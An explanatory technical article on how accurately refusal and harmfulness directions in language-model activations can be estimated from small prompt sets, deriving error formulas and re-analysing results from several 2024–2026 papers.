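# How reliably safety directions in language model activations can be estimated from a limited set of prompts

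## What a safety direction is and how an estimate of it can go wrong

A safety direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks some safety-relevant property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. Researchers estimate one by running the model on two groups of prompts that differ in the property and comparing the activations from each group. The groups usually contain from about ten to a few hundred prompts, while the activation space has thousands of dimensions. A different sample of prompts would give a different direction, and the size of the difference varies a good deal from one property to the next.

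### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Research on safety directions mostly uses activations taken from this sum. The length of the list is the model's width. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports a width of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and 5,120 for two larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series.

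A prompt produces a separate activation at each layer and token position, so researchers have to choose which to use. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token prompt yields 640 activations. Most researchers use activations near the end of the prompt, because a token's activation can carry information only about the text up to that point. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring the safety of model variants, uses the last token before the model starts its reply. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the activation at the answer letter.

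Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing the layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses three fixed depths, at 36, 62.5 and 75 percent of the way through the network. Tsatsos instead chose whichever layer best separated prompts outside the fitting set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which of eight groups of prompts Tsatsos had set aside for testing.

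### Contrast sets

The two groups of prompts make up a contrast set. The groups may be unpaired, with harmful requests in one and harmless requests in the other. They can also consist of pairs that differ only in the property of interest, such as the same question followed by an answer that shows a behaviour and by one that does not. Pairing cancels out whatever the two members of a pair have in common. If the groups are unpaired, any other difference between them (length, vocabulary, tone) becomes part of the estimated direction along with harmfulness.

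XSTest, a public suite of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, is designed to limit this leakage by using the same alarming words in both classes. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos found that a classifier given only the text still reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. AUC is the share of all possible pairings of an unsafe prompt with a safe one in which the unsafe prompt gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers on the activations of four models reached 0.878 to 0.931. Part of what an activation classifier detects is therefore available from the wording alone.

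### Four ways to get a direction

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the activations of the prompts with the property and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for those without it. The simplest estimator is the difference in means:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j .$$

When the prompts come in pairs, this equals the average of the paired differences $d_i = x_i - y_i$. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that people also use the name "difference of means" for methods that take a single pair and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, without averaging.

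Another estimator takes the first principal component of the paired differences, the unit vector along which they vary most around their own average $\bar d$:

$$\hat v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(v\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\big)^2 .$$

Its sign is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variance, and someone has to choose which end means "harmful".

A linear classifier, or probe, gives a direction as a by-product. Logistic regression fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

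$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible, and $w$ is then the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study the same construction under the name it has in research on explaining neural networks.

To keep more than one dimension, researchers stack the paired differences as the rows of a matrix $H$ and take its top $k$ right singular vectors. These are the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $V$, that capture the most squared length:

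$$\hat V_k = \arg\max_{V^\top V = I_k} \|HV\|_F^2 .$$

The space they span is a safety subspace of rank $k$. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, built subspaces both this way and from principal components. Principal component analysis differs in that it first subtracts $\bar d$ from every row of $H$.

Subtracting the mean can turn the estimated direction by a right angle. Suppose two pairs in a plane have differences $(4,3)$ and $(4,-3)$. Their mean is $(4,0)$, so the difference in means points along the first axis. Subtracting the mean leaves $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, so the first principal component points along the second axis. The top singular vector of the uncentred matrix points along the first axis, like the mean, because the squared components sum to 32 on that axis and 18 on the second. If the shared part shrinks so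 that the differences are $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$, the sums become 8 and 18, and the top singular vector switches to the second axis. When the two sums are nearly equal, a handful of prompts can determine which axis it follows.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, made the same criticism of principal components and tested it. They proved that the mean difference is the single shift that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. This result is fairly weak because the mean minimises squared distance for any set of vectors, including differences that have nothing to do with behaviour. Their experiment is stronger evidence. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering with the mean difference produced the target answer 90 percent of the time, compared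 with 80 percent for the classifier's direction and 64 percent for the first principal component.

The mean difference and the classifier can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose the two groups have means that differ by $(2,2)$, and both have variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. If the groups are Gaussian, the best classifier puts less weight on the noisier axis. Its weights point along $(2, 0.5)$, which is 31 degrees away from the mean difference. So the population direction, the one that unlimited prompts from the same source would give, depends on the estimator as well as the source of prompts.

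### What people do with the result

A safety direction can be used to monitor requests. The monitor scores each incoming request by the position of its activations along the direction and flags requests that score above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a practical reason for this: separate text classifiers for requests and replies can add considerable delay and computation, while a probe like this one reuses activations that the model already computes.

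Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it generates text. It has uses besides safety. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steered for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness.

Huang and colleagues use refusal directions to give each modified version of a model a single safety score from 0 to 100. They estimate the directions in the officially released model, then measure how closely the modified version's activations align with them. They can then score a new version without generating any replies, but an error in the estimated directions affects every later score.

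### How few prompts are usual

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts per class, citing as precedent the public code for Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on a single refusal direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 pairs by default and is unusual in checking how much the number of pairs matters.

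| Source | Property | Prompts behind each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | refusal | 11 unsafe, 11 safe |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance | 32 per class |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | various behaviours | about 50 pairs |
| Venkatesh and Kurapath | five traits | 50 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | refusal | 200 pairs |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | 36 behaviour datasets | 250 pairs |
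| Tsatsos | harmful requests | up to 200 unsafe, 250 safe |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | refusal | 450 per class |

Every entry is far below the number of coordinates in a typical activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate a few hundred points in general position, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the fitting prompts is therefore no evidence that the direction means anything, and only prompts outside the fitting set can provide that evidence. The difference in means is much less able to fit arbitrary labels, but computing it still requires estimating thousands of averages from the same few prompts.

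### Measuring how far apart two directions are

The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

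Principal angles measure how the orientations of two subspaces differ. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. For example, suppose one plane in three-dimensional space is spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and another by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$. Then $U^\top V$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The planes share a line and are tilted 53 degrees apart around it. Comparing the spanning vectors one by one can mislead, because different pairs of vectors can span the same plane. If an analyst rotates both spanning vectors by 45 degrees within their plane, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the original vector, but the plane is the same and both principal angles are zero.

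Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so cosines there have to be judged against a different baseline than in two or three dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first one, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of $1/d$. The typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude. For $d=4{,}096$, that is $1/64$, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

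A cosine of 0.5 is thus 32 times the chance level, which is too large to attribute to luck. It also corresponds to a 60-degree angle, so a quarter of one unit vector's squared length lies along the other vector and three quarters is perpendicular to it. Some papers call directions with a cosine of 0.5 "related" and others call them "distinct", and both descriptions can be right.

How much such an angle matters depends on how the direction is used. For monitoring, Tsatsos works out a simple case in which the two classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal width. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction then keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. Under these assumptions, a probe's AUC of 0.93 would fall to about 0.90 at 30 degrees and to about 0.77 at 60. The effect was smaller in real activations. When Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to successors trained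 on the outputs of a reasoning model, AUC changed by about 0.01 at most, although the safety direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees.

The 1/64 yardstick also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of real activations. A few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values and can dominate the dot product. For example, the vectors $(100,3,4)$ and $(100,-4,3)$ have a cosine of 0.998, although their last two coordinates are perpendicular. A high raw cosine may therefore reflect two or three very large coordinates more than harmfulness. Tsatsos found that, without rescaling, the cosine between a base model's safety direction and its successor's ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across overlapping subsets of the same prompts. Tsatsos declined to interpret those figures and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing the directions.

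### Sampling error, between-set variation and uniqueness

An estimate can disappoint for three separate reasons, and more prompts cure only one of them.

Sampling error is the gap between the estimated direction and the population direction that comes from using a finite number of prompts. For a difference in means, it grows with the variance of the activations relative to the squared length of the true mean difference, and it shrinks as prompts are added. Drawing new prompts from the same source can reveal this error. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* does this by comparing directions from small random subsets with a reference direction from 500 pairs. For classifier directions, Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance from randomly drawing reference examples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. They separated that variance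 from the effects of changing the layer or the examples of the concept itself, which more sampling does not remove.

Between-set variation is the difference among the population directions of different prompt sources. A thousand requests for help with crimes and a thousand requests for hateful text would each give a precise estimate of a direction, but the two directions might still differ. Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of 53 to 66 degrees) among directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. These cosines alone can't separate between-set variation from sampling noise, because noise in two estimates usually lowers the cosine between them even when the underlying directions coincide. Separating the two requires a baseline from repeated draws within the same category, which Joad and colleagues made where they had enough prompts.

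There may also be no single correct direction to estimate. A difference in means computed from a sample estimates its population value, but that value may not be the only direction for refusal or politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean difference and a principal component for each trait from the same prompt pairs. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either had much the same measured effect on the model's text. When different directions have such similar measured effects, even a perfectly stable estimate of one shows that the procedure is repeatable but not whether the model relies on that direction.

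## A refusal direction from 32 prompts per class

Measuring sampling error requires enough prompts to draw many fresh samples. Joad and colleagues had enough for refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model that Google introduced in *Gemma 2* (2024). They contrasted harmful requests that were refused with benign requests that were answered, using layer 20 activations at the token just before the reply.

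Their pool held 11,872 harmful and 8,048 benign prompts, and they used the difference in means over the whole pool as the reference direction. They then drew 100 non-overlapping samples of 32 prompts per class, computed a direction from each and took its cosine with the reference. The cosines averaged 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a range from 0.90 to 0.98. The average cosine corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees from the reference, the lowest to 26 degrees and the highest to 11.

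*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a width of 3,584 for this model, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017. A short derivation shows why 32 prompts per class can estimate 3,584 averages this well and what error to expect from other numbers of prompts.

### Deriving the error

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the true mean activations of the two groups, and let $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, which is the population direction. A sample of $n$ prompts per class gives

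$$\hat v = \Delta + e,$$

where $e$ is the sampling error, a vector that averages zero over repeated samples.

To find the typical length of $e$, start with one coordinate. If it has variance $s^2$ across the prompts of a group, its average over $n$ independent prompts has variance $s^2/n$. Adding this up over all coordinates and both groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \frac{S}{n},$$

where $S$ is the summed variance of every coordinate in both groups. The activations need not be Gaussian. As the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes, the mean squared error of a sample mean is the total variance divided by $n$ for any distribution that has a mean and a covariance matrix.

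The error has no reason to point along $\Delta$. If the activations vary in many directions, nearly all of $e$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$, so the two vectors form the short sides of a right triangle with $\hat v$ as its long side:

$$\|\hat v\|^2 \approx \|\Delta\|^2 + \frac{S}{n}.$$

The cosine between the estimate and the population direction is the length of $\Delta$ divided by the length of $\hat v$. Define the noise ratio $R = S/\|\Delta\|^2$, the summed variance of both groups relative to the squared length of the true mean difference. Then

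$$\cos(\hat v, \Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + R/n}}.$$

An equivalent form is $\tan\theta \approx \sqrt{R/n}$, so four times as many prompts halve the tangent of the angle.

For example, suppose the true mean difference has length 10 and each group has a total variance of 135. Then $S = 270$ and $R = 2.7$. With 32 prompts per class, the squared length of the error is about $270/32 = 8.4$, so its length is about 2.9. The estimate has length $\sqrt{108.4} = 10.4$, and its cosine with the population direction is $10/10.4 = 0.96$.

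A researcher without a huge reference pool can only compare one estimate with another. For two independent samples with errors $e$ and $e'$, the dot product of the estimates is

$$\hat v\cdot\hat v' = \|\Delta\|^2 + \Delta\cdot e + \Delta\cdot e' + e\cdot e'.$$

The last three terms average zero because the errors are independent of each other and have mean zero. Dividing by the two lengths leaves

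$$\cos(\hat v, \hat v') \approx \frac{1}{1 + R/n}.$$

The expected cosine between two independent estimates is the square of each estimate's cosine with the population direction. Two estimates therefore tend to differ from each other more than either differs from the population direction, and comparing them without correcting for this makes each look less accurate than it is.

The derivation also predicts that small samples give mean differences that are too long, because noise adds length without adding signal. A long mean difference from a few prompts is therefore not evidence of a strong signal. At $R = 2.7$, the mean difference is about 16 percent too long with 8 prompts per class and 4 percent too long with 32. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern. As the researchers added examples, the raw differences between positive and negative examples shrank, and steering with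 them improved.

Statisticians have proved a version of the cosine formula. A limit theorem in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) covers a family of discriminant directions that has the mean difference as its limiting case, and it allows groups of different sizes. If the groups have total variances $S_1$ and $S_2$ and contribute $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, the cosine becomes

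$$\cos(\hat v,\Delta) \approx \left(1 + \frac{S_1/n_1 + S_2/n_2}{\|\Delta\|^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The theorem holds for Gaussian data as the number of dimensions grows and the sample sizes stay fixed. It requires the squared mean difference to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the variance to be spread over many directions. Under these conditions, the angle between the estimated and population directions does not shrink to zero. But if the groups also have equal sizes and equal variances, a classifier built on the estimated direction labels new points correctly with a probability that tends to 1. An estimated direction can therefore classify new prompts almost perfectly and still be far from the population direction.

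### Why the width of the model does not matter

The formula depends on the total variance $S$ and the length of the mean difference $\|\Delta\|$, but not on the number of coordinates. Adding a thousand coordinates that take the same value for every prompt would change neither quantity. Duplicating every coordinate would double the width, $S$ and $\|\Delta\|^2$, leaving $R$ the same. Extra coordinates make the estimate worse only when they add proportionally more to $S$ than to $\|\Delta\|^2$. $R$ therefore also depends on how the activations are scaled, since dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the relative contributions of low-variance and high-variance coordinates.

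The number of directions does affect how closely individual samples follow the formula. The relevant count is the effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. When the effective rank is high, many small independent errors add up to almost the same total each time. The total varies more from sample to sample when the effective rank is low, because a few directions then account for most of the noise.

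Joad and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.01 for the cosines of the 100 small samples. If Gemma's noise were Gaussian and equally strong in all 3,584 directions, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.001. About 30 equally noisy directions would produce the reported figure. This estimate is loose because the figure is rounded (anything from about 10 to 160 directions would fit), and a few unusual prompts could also have widened the spread. Even so, the noise seems to occupy tens of directions rather than thousands.

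### Fitting the noise ratio and testing it

Setting the cosine formula equal to 0.96 at $n = 32$ gives

$$R = 32\left(\frac{1}{0.96^2} - 1\right) \approx 2.7.$$

Because 0.96 is rounded, the noise ratio $R$ could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.1. The large pool is a good stand-in for unlimited prompts, because at this noise ratio its direction should be only about one degree from the one unlimited prompts would give. With $R = 2.7$, the formula predicts the following.

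| Prompts per class | Cosine to population direction | Angle | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.86 | 30° | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 22° | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 |

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) first estimated a safety refusal direction from 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, and later from an expanded set of 120 pairs. If Gemma's noise ratio applied to the models in that paper, the larger set would have cut the expected error from 30 degrees to under 9. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) used 128 training prompts per class.

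The formula has one free parameter, so it will always match the number it was fitted to and needs testing on a different one. Joad and colleagues also compared small samples with a reference that was itself one random sample of 32 prompts per class, and the cosine averaged 0.90. The formula predicts 0.92. The use of a single reference could explain this small gap, because the reference's own error affects every comparison and averaging over many samples doesn't remove it. If the reference had a cosine of 0.94 to the population direction, the average would be $0.96 \times 0.94 = 0.90$, and 0.94 is well inside the range that the 100 samples covered.

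The split-half cosines allow another test, which does not require a value for $R$. If each half is as large as the small samples, the split-half cosine should equal the square of the cosine between a small-sample direction and the large-pool direction. For refused harmful against answered benign prompts, the cosine to the large-pool direction is 0.96, and its square, 0.92, matches the reported split-half cosine. Joad and colleagues repeated the analysis for refused against answered harmful prompts and got a cosine of 0.93 to the large-pool direction. Its square, 0.86, also matches the reported split-half cosine.

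The text of the appendix gives the average cosine to the large-pool direction as 0.96, but a table there gives 0.92. The 0.96 figure fits the other results better. If 0.92 were right, $R$ would be 5.8 and the directions from two small samples would have a cosine of only about 0.85, well below the reported 0.90 and 0.92.

All of these cosines appear to come from samples of about one size, so they test the relation between the two formulas but not how the error falls as $n$ grows. The predicted fall assumes that prompts are independent draws. If a dataset contains many rewordings of the same few requests, 128 prompts may carry only as much information as 40 independent ones.

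The value 2.7 also comes from one model, layer, token position and pool of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports cosines above 0.9 after resampling the prompts used to estimate its refusal directions, except in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, where the cosines were between 0.7 and 0.8.

### Steering with 32 and with 128 prompts

Joad and colleagues also checked whether estimating the directions from more prompts would change their effect. They steered Gemma towards refusal with directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, estimated first from 32 prompts per class and then from up to 128. They tested both versions on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Accuracy and the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts each changed by at most 0.04.

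This evidence of stability is weaker than it looks because only 4 of the 11 categories had 128 non-compliant prompts available. The larger set had 47 prompts for hate speech and 48 for unqualified advice, only about 50% more than the 32 in the smaller set.

The steering was also so strong that a difference would have been hard to detect. In five categories, all three measures changed by exactly zero. In these categories, the direction from 32 prompts had already made the model refuse all 200 test prompts, so a better direction could not have raised that number. A comparison at a tenth of the strength would have been more sensitive, because the model refused only 20 to 29 percent of benign prompts at that level.

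The largest change was a drop of 0.04 in the refusal rate for incomplete requests. For that category, at the same steering strength and with 32 prompts, one table in the paper reports a refusal rate on harmful prompts of 0.92 and another reports 0.98. Whatever caused that difference of 0.06 could also have caused the drop of 0.04.

In any case, the cosine formula predicts that adding prompts will have only a small effect on steering. Joad and colleagues scaled each direction to unit length and multiplied it by 100 before adding it. The component along the population direction is therefore 96 units at a cosine of 0.96 and 99 units at a cosine of 0.99. If that component accounts for most of the steering effect, going from 32 to 128 prompts is like increasing the steering strength by 3 percent. Steering results can therefore stay almost constant while the angle to the population direction halves.

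### Agreement within a category

Directions from small samples agreed even more closely when the prompts came from a single category or dataset. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts per class from one category or dataset at a time and compared the resulting directions. The average cosines ranged from 0.956 to 0.990, compared with the 0.92 that the formula gives for two samples from the large mixed pool.

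Some of this agreement is an artefact of small pools. SorryBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, supplied only 50 prompts on hate speech and 50 on unqualified advice. Two random draws of $n$ prompts from a pool of $N$ share $n^2/N$ prompts on average, so two draws of 32 from a pool of 50 share about 20. Both estimates then contain the same noise from those 20 prompts, and the term $e\cdot e'$ no longer averages zero. If the two groups come from pools of $N_1$ and $N_2$ prompts, the expected cosine rises to

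$$\cos(\hat v,\hat v') \approx \frac{1 + \dfrac{S_1/N_1 + S_2/N_2}{\|\Delta\|^2}}{1 + R/n}.$$

The SorryBench categories have no benign prompts, so Joad and colleagues drew them from WildGuard-Mix, which has 430. Two benign samples of 32 share only two or three prompts. With $R = 2.7$, equal variances and pools of 50 and 430, the formula gives 0.95, compared with 0.92 for independent samples.

The same correction lowers the reported hate-speech cosine from 0.989 to about 0.98 and the advice cosine from 0.977 to about 0.96. It barely changes the reported 0.990 for assistance with crimes, which has a pool of 128 non-compliant prompts after filtering. Overlap therefore inflates these figures but does not explain all of the agreement.

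The rest probably comes from the narrowness of the categories. Requests about crime resemble each other more than harmful requests in general do, which lowers the variance. The average of a mixed sample also varies with how many prompts of each type it happens to include. The same pattern appears in CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, where samples from the whole dataset had an average cosine of 0.956 and samples from its five individual categories had averages of 0.975 to 0.989.

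A consistent difference in length or phrasing between SorryBench's prompts and WildGuard-Mix's would also raise the agreement, because it would lengthen $\Delta$ and so lower $R$. Such a difference can't fully explain the high agreement, because WildGuard-Mix and XSTest each supplied both groups of prompts for their own directions and still had agreements of 0.983 and 0.986.

With this much agreement inside categories, sampling noise is far too small to explain the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them.

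### Refused benign prompts

Refused harmful requests differ from answered benign ones both in harmfulness and in whether the model refused, so comparing the two groups mixes these properties. Joad and colleagues also compared refused with answered prompts while holding harmfulness fixed. These comparisons isolate refusal better but give noisier directions.

| Contrast | Split-half cosine | Noise ratio relative to the top row |
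|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful vs answered benign | 0.92 | 1 |
| Refused harmful vs answered harmful | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| Refused benign vs answered benign | 0.77 | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated from the formula for two estimates, which gives $R/n = 1/c - 1$ for a split-half cosine $c$. The calculation assumes that the halves were the same size in all three contrasts.

A likely reason is that matching the groups on harmfulness removes part of the mean difference but leaves most of the variance. If the total variance were the same in every contrast, a noise ratio 3.4 times as large would imply that the mean difference between refused and answered benign prompts is a little over half as long as the one in the top row. Refused benign prompts may also be more varied, which would raise the variance.

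A split-half cosine of 0.77 understates the quality of the direction itself. Each half has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.77} = 0.88$ to the population direction, an angle of 29 degrees. A direction computed from both halves together does better, at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.54}{1.77}} \approx 0.93,$$

or 21 degrees. This is the Spearman–Brown correction, long used to judge the reliability of tests. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses the same expression as a way to estimate the best score that a model of brain recordings could reach given the noise in them.

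Sampling noise does not explain why this direction differs from the usual one. Directions estimated from small samples of refused and answered benign prompts had an average cosine of 0.10 with the direction estimated from a large pool of refused harmful and answered benign prompts. Sampling error multiplies this cosine by the cosine between an estimated direction and its own population direction, which is about 0.88 here. With unlimited prompts, the average would be about $0.10/0.88 = 0.11$, so the two directions would still be nearly perpendicular.

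The benign contrast has 3.4 times the noise ratio of the usual contrast, so it needs 3.4 times as many prompts for the same accuracy. The usual contrast reached 0.96 with 32 prompts per class, and matching that would take about 110 refused and 110 answered benign prompts.

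## Thirty-six behaviours and why some need more prompts than others

Gemma's refusal direction needs few prompts because its noise ratio is low, but many other behaviours are noisier. The broadest measurement is in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis by Joschka Braun. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The numbers may not hold for current models, but the arithmetic that explains them applies to any difference in means.

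### The convergence experiment

Each behaviour has a dataset of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. In the dataset on short-sighted choices, for example, one question is a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer attached, and recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token. The direction is the average difference between the paired activations.

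For every dataset, Braun averaged 500 pairs to get a reference direction. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs from the same 500, with 25 draws at each size, and took the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

### Correcting for a reference drawn from the same pool

These cosines overstate how accurate the estimates are. A subset of 150 pairs makes up 30 percent of the data behind the reference, so the subset's direction and the reference share some noise. Using all 500 pairs would give a cosine of exactly 1, however noisy the data were. Error in the reference also lowers the cosine, but the shared noise has the larger effect.

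The error formula gives the size of the correction. For paired prompts, $S$ is the variance of the paired differences, summed over all coordinates, and $R = S/\|\Delta\|^2$ as before. Let $N$ be the number of pairs in the pool and $m$ the number in the subset. The average of a random subset equals the pool average in expectation, so the dot product of the two directions is about the squared length of the reference, $\|\Delta\|^2(1+R/N)$. The subset's direction has a squared length of about $\|\Delta\|^2(1+R/m)$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

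$$\cos(\hat v_m,\hat v_N) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+R/N}{1+R/m}} = \frac{\cos(\hat v_m,\Delta)}{\cos(\hat v_N,\Delta)}.$$

A subset's cosine to the population direction equals its reported cosine times the reference's own cosine to the population direction. A reported 0.95 with $m=150$ and $N=500$ implies $R \approx 24$. At that noise ratio the reference has a cosine of 0.977 to the population direction, so the subset has $0.95 \times 0.977 = 0.93$. The same calculation turns a reported 0.90 at 100 pairs into 0.87. With a reference built from 500 fresh pairs, the experiment would have reported about 0.91 at 150 pairs, which is too low because there would be no shared noise to offset the reference's error.

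Taking the reference from the same pool of pairs also raises the chance level. If a behaviour had no effect on the average activation, $\Delta$ would be zero and the expected cosine would be $\sqrt{m/N}$. For 150 pairs out of 500, that is 0.55, far above the 0.016 typical of two random directions. A cosine of 0.5 with such a reference can therefore come from noise alone.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports that directions estimated from 200 to 500 samples agree at cosines above 0.99. For independent sets of 200 pairs, that would require a noise ratio $R$ of about 2. At $R = 24$, the cosine would be only 0.89. The claim may hold for the least noisy behaviours or for samples that overlap heavily, but it can't hold for independent samples of most of these behaviours.

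### Directional agreement determines the noise ratio

Some datasets converge faster because their paired differences point in more similar directions. Directional agreement measures this similarity as the average cosine $a$ between each difference and the mean difference. If $a$ were 1, one pair would be enough to find the direction.

The link to $R$ is simple if all the differences have the same length $L$. Their components along $\Delta$ average $\|\Delta\|$, so $a = \|\Delta\|/L$. The squared length $L^2$ is the sum of $\|\Delta\|^2$ and the variance $S$. Therefore

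$$R = \frac{L^2-\|\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = \frac{1}{a^2}-1.$$

If $a$ is the cosine of an angle $\varphi$, this is $R = \tan^2\varphi$.

Braun found that single differences were about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Directional agreement was therefore about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets, which puts $R$ at about 3, and below 0.25 in the least steerable, which puts $R$ above 15. Differences in length raise these values slightly, for example from 3 to 3.2 if lengths vary by 20 percent around their average. The range is consistent with the convergence curves, where a reported cosine above 0.95 at 150 pairs implies that $R$ is below 24.

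With few pairs, directional agreement comes out too high because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. Pure noise would give about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for 10. The average cosine between the differences from two separate pairs does not have this bias. It equals $a^2$ when the lengths are equal, so a researcher with a small prompt set can estimate $R$ as the reciprocal of that average, minus one.

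### How many pairs a target cosine requires

Solving the error formula for the number of pairs gives

$$n = R\,\frac{c^2}{1-c^2} = \frac{\tan^2\varphi}{\tan^2\theta},$$

where $c$ is the target cosine to the population direction and $\theta$ is the corresponding angle. The table gives rounded results.

| Directional agreement | $R$ | Pairs for 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
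| 0.50 | 3 | 13 | 28 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 64 | 140 | 740 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 100 | 220 | 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 99 | 420 | 920 | 4,900 |

Refusal in Gemma has an $R$ of around 2.7, which puts it near the top row. A researcher who settled on 32 prompts for refusal and used the same number for a behaviour with $R = 24$ would get a cosine of about 0.76, an angle of 41 degrees.

The calculation assumes that the noise is spread over many directions, which is clearly false for some of these datasets. An appendix table in the thesis gives the average cosine between directions estimated from different subsets of each dataset. The most steerable dataset averages 0.90. The dataset ranked 34th averages 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so some of its cosines must be strongly negative. Noise spread over many directions would produce cosines clustered around one positive value. In this dataset, a single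 direction seems to dominate, and its sign changes from subset to subset.

The answer token is a likely cause. When B is the answer that shows the behaviour, the paired difference includes the step from A to B, and when A is that answer it includes the reverse. Suppose this step is perpendicular to the behaviour's own contribution and four times as long. A subset with seven pairs of the first kind and three of the second keeps 0.4 of the step, or 1.6 times the behaviour's contribution. A subset with three and seven keeps the same amount with the opposite sign. The cosine between the two directions is then

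$$\frac{1-1.6^2}{1+1.6^2} \approx -0.44.$$

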